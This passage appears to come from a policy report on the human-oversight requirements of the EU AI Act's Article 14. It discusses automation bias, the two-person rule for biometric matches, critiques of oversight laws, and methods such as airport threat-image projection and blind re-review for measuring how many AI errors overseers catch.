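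| 3 | Oversight measures suit the system's risks, autonomy and context; the provider builds them in or specifies them for the organisation using the system |
| 4(a) | Overseers can understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies |
| 4(b) | They can stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much (automation bias) |
| 4(c) | They can interpret its output correctly |
| 4(d) | They can decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output |
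| 4(e) | They can intervene, or bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or similar procedure |
| 5 | For certain biometric systems, at least two people separately verify and confirm an identification before anyone acts on it |

Most of these duties fall on the provider, who must design and supply the system so that people can oversee it. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

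Paragraph 4(a) comes closest to a duty to catch errors, but it requires only that overseers be able to monitor the system "as appropriate and proportionate". A provider could supply clear instructions and a good display without knowing whether overseers catch 20 percent or 90 percent of faults.

Clause 4(b), on automation bias, assumes that awareness helps. In Skitka's flight simulation, however, explaining such errors beforehand helped students resist wrong instructions but did not help them notice what their computer aid had missed. A provider that only warns overseers about automation bias might therefore satisfy the wording of the clause while doing little to help them detect what the system misses.

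Under 4(d) and 4(e), overseers have the power to act once they suspect a fault. This power matters because an employee who spots an error but needs a manager's permission to correct it may let it through. But it doesn't help an overseer who hasn't noticed the error. The operator of Uber's test car, for example, could have braked at any moment, but she was looking at her phone. Overseers can also use this power to override correct outputs.

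### Two people confirming a match

The two-person rule covers remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces in a crowd with photographs of wanted people. It does not apply to police, migration, border or asylum uses where applying it would be disproportionate under EU or national law. False matches in these uses could be among the most harmful.

How much the second person adds depends on how independent the two judgements are. Suppose the software proposes 1,000 false matches and either person working alone would wrongly confirm 10 percent of them, which is the handbook's value for a routine check with a list.

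| Situation | First person confirms | Both confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Each judges independently | 100 | 10 |
| Second person knows that the first agreed (high dependence) | 100 | 55 |
| Same, and both are also influenced by the software's match (high dependence) | 550 | 426 |

The last row extends the handbook's formula from colleagues to a machine, so it is only a rough guide. High dependence on the software raises each person's miss rate from 10 to 55 percent. The second person, who also knows that the first agreed, then misses 77.5 percent of the errors that remain. The rule then lets through more than 40 times as many false matches as multiplying the two 10 percent miss rates would give.

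Article 14 requires the two people to verify the match "separately". This could mean that neither may see the other's answer, or only that each must do their own check. The Act's explanatory notes, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, allow both people to come from the same organisation and one of them to be the person operating the system. An operator who has just run the search and wants a result is not ideally placed to judge the match independently.

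Process safety guidance is much more demanding about second checks. The Leadership Group lets analysts claim a benefit from a second check only if they can explain how the checker would spot an error that the first person missed. It gives the example of a checker who confirms that a valve is closed but relies on the first operator to have chosen the right valve. Similarly, two people could agree that a face matches the photograph on file even though the file has the wrong name on it.

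An organisation could make the two people's checks less dependent on each other by hiding each person's answer from the other. It could also show them several pairs of faces without revealing which pair the software had matched. But if each person independently rejects 5 percent of true matches, requiring both to agree loses nearly 10 percent of them.

### Whether oversight duties do harm

Some critics argue that laws like this can be worse than having no oversight rule. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly can't do the oversight they require. In this view, the promise of a human overseer makes a faulty algorithm seem acceptable, so an agency adopts it without fixing its problems. When it causes harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the overseer. Green added, in comments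 reported in the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), that overseers have many cases to review on a tight schedule.

The lawyer Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, describes such an overseer as a "liability sponge". After the fatal Uber crash in Arizona, the company settled with the victim's family, while prosecutors charged the operator with negligent homicide. Htin argues that a regulator who requires people to do a task they cannot reliably perform is in effect requiring them to break the law. The problem is worst when an organisation uses AI to detect things people can't, such as a tumour too faint for a doctor to see, because the doctor can't check the answer by looking.

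The experiments with AI output support part of this criticism, because people missed too many wrong answers for a law to rely on overseers to catch them. But catching even a third of serious errors is useful if the overseer changes few correct outputs to wrong ones. The claim that oversight rules make bad algorithms acceptable is harder to establish, because a survey of policies can show what oversight they provide for, but not whether an agency would have rejected the algorithm without that provision.

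Defenders of oversight can reply that it has purposes other than catching each error as it happens, such as allowing appeals. Someone refused a benefit can ask an official to look again and can point out what the system got wrong. The official then has something specific to check, which is when human checking works best. If 1 percent of all decisions are wrong but 20 percent of appealed decisions are, an official who reviews appeals sees errors 20 times as often as one who reviews every decision, and should miss a smaller share of them. But appeals do not help with errors in a person's favour or with decisions that people never learn about.

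Another purpose of human oversight is to have someone who can stop a system that has gone badly wrong. An overseer who catches only a fifth of errors will almost certainly notice some if the system makes 100 in a week. But the overseer also has to recognise the pattern and report it, which most physicians in the heart-sound experiment did not do.

Oversight can also make a named person answerable for a decision. The fairness of this depends mainly on whether the person had the time, information and authority to decide differently. Htin would keep human oversight but put more of the legal duty on companies. Companies that use AI would have to train overseers on its failures and design the work to keep them involved, for example by making a judge write down reasons before seeing a risk score. Developers would have to show that they followed a recognised safety standard.

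Htin's proposed remedies include making people decide before they see the AI's answer, which has helped in some experiments but not in others. They also include displays that highlight what influenced the AI, which resemble the explanations that have generally worked poorly. Htin's case for a duty of care is therefore stronger than the case for any particular design. Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the planned oversight works, before the public decides whether to allow the algorithm. Both approaches would be more convincing if organisations measured how many errors their overseers catch.

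### Testing overseers on the job

For years, airport X-ray machines have inserted pictures of guns, knives and bombs into the images of passengers' bags and recorded whether the security officer, or screener, notices them. The idea is older than airport screening. Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, trace it to 1964, when the psychologist Donald Broadbent discussed people who monitored radar or inspected factory goods.

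In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analysed almost 1.2 million of these false images, which 728 screeners saw over four years at a European airport. The target was to add a false image to 2.9 percent of bags. A screener who suspected a threat pressed a button and learned at once whether it was a false image. If so, the screener had to examine the bag again with the image removed.

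Buser and colleagues tested whether screeners' scores on the false images predicted their results in 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners found 79 percent of these items. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with nearly 50 percent higher odds of finding the item, which for an average test would raise the chance from 79 to about 85 percent.

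The false images are useful for comparing screeners, but scores on them overstate how many real threats people find. Screeners caught a larger share of the false images than of the real items, probably because some images look artificial or are too easy. Scores also rose over the four years, and Buser and colleagues could not tell whether screeners had improved or had learned to recognise the pictures.

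On average, a screener had to see 125 images before 70 percent of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people rather than chance. Reaching 80 percent, the recommended minimum if a low score has consequences, took 214 images. An average screener saw 345 in six months.

The same test could work for a person who reviews AI-drafted hospital letters. If a reviewer also needed 214 planted errors, at the same rate of 2.9 percent, the test would require about 7,400 letters. At five minutes each, reviewing them would take 615 hours, only 18 of which would be spent on letters with planted errors. The hospital would also have to write realistic errors and make sure none reached a patient.

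Airports run the test continuously, which avoids some of the distortion that planted errors usually cause. Screeners see false threat images often, partly to keep them expecting threats. The measured rate therefore applies to their normal work, but only for real threats that resemble the false ones. A screener who learns that a bag contains no false image may also assume that the bag is safe.

Airport data can also show when overseers need a break. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre, describes a study of false images in which, when screeners were busy, detection fell by 2 percent after ten minutes and then fell faster. EU rules let screeners examine images for only 20 minutes at a time, according to *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*. Article 14 has no equivalent limit for people who oversee AI.

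The airport study measured only missed threats because the system did not record false alarms in a usable form. Anyone testing people who oversee AI would also need to count the times they wrongly override it.

Another method, blind re-review, needs no planted errors. A second person rechecks some outputs without knowing what the first decided. Suppose an overseer checks 10,000 outputs and correctly rejects 80 faulty ones. A second reviewer rechecks 1,000 of the 9,900 approved outputs, mixed with some rejected ones to hide the first decision, and finds four faults among the approved ones. That suggests the overseer missed about 40 faults in all and caught 80 of 120, or 67 percent. Because this estimate rests on only four faults, the true figure could be anywhere from 44 to 88 percent. If the second reviewer also misses half of the faults, the best estimate drops to 50 percent. At five minutes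 each, rechecking the 1,000 approved outputs alone would take 83 hours.

An organisation can also give overseers a set of old cases with known answers, such as scans from patients whose diagnosis later became certain. This measures both misses and false overrides and takes only a few hours. But the overseers know they are taking a test, and the set usually contains many more errors than their ordinary work. The yearly examinations of US reactor operators work in much the same way.

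### Checklists or evidence

In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) expect tests of compliance with Article 14 to fall somewhere between a checklist and an experiment. An auditor with a checklist would confirm that the system has a stop button and that someone has told the overseer about automation bias. In an experiment, overseers would monitor the system for a set time while researchers recorded which errors they caught and whether they overrode the right outputs.

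The checklist is cheap, but an overseer who catches nothing could pass it. The experiment measures what the law is meant to achieve, but it requires expertise that small companies rarely have. Its results may not apply to a different workplace, and a company might have to repeat it whenever the AI or the staff changed. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two by running an experiment when the checklist gives no clear answer. When they wrote, European and international standards bodies were still drafting the standards that would put the requirement into practice.

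Those bodies could borrow a rule from process safety. British industry guidance on safety alarms, summarised by HSE, requires that the operator performance a company claims be "stated and verified". Under a similar rule, an AI provider would have to state what share of the system's faults an overseer catches, how many correct outputs the overseer makes wrong, and how long each check takes. It would then need to support those figures with evidence from planted faults or blind re-review, and to gather new evidence after any update that changed the kinds of mistake the system makes.
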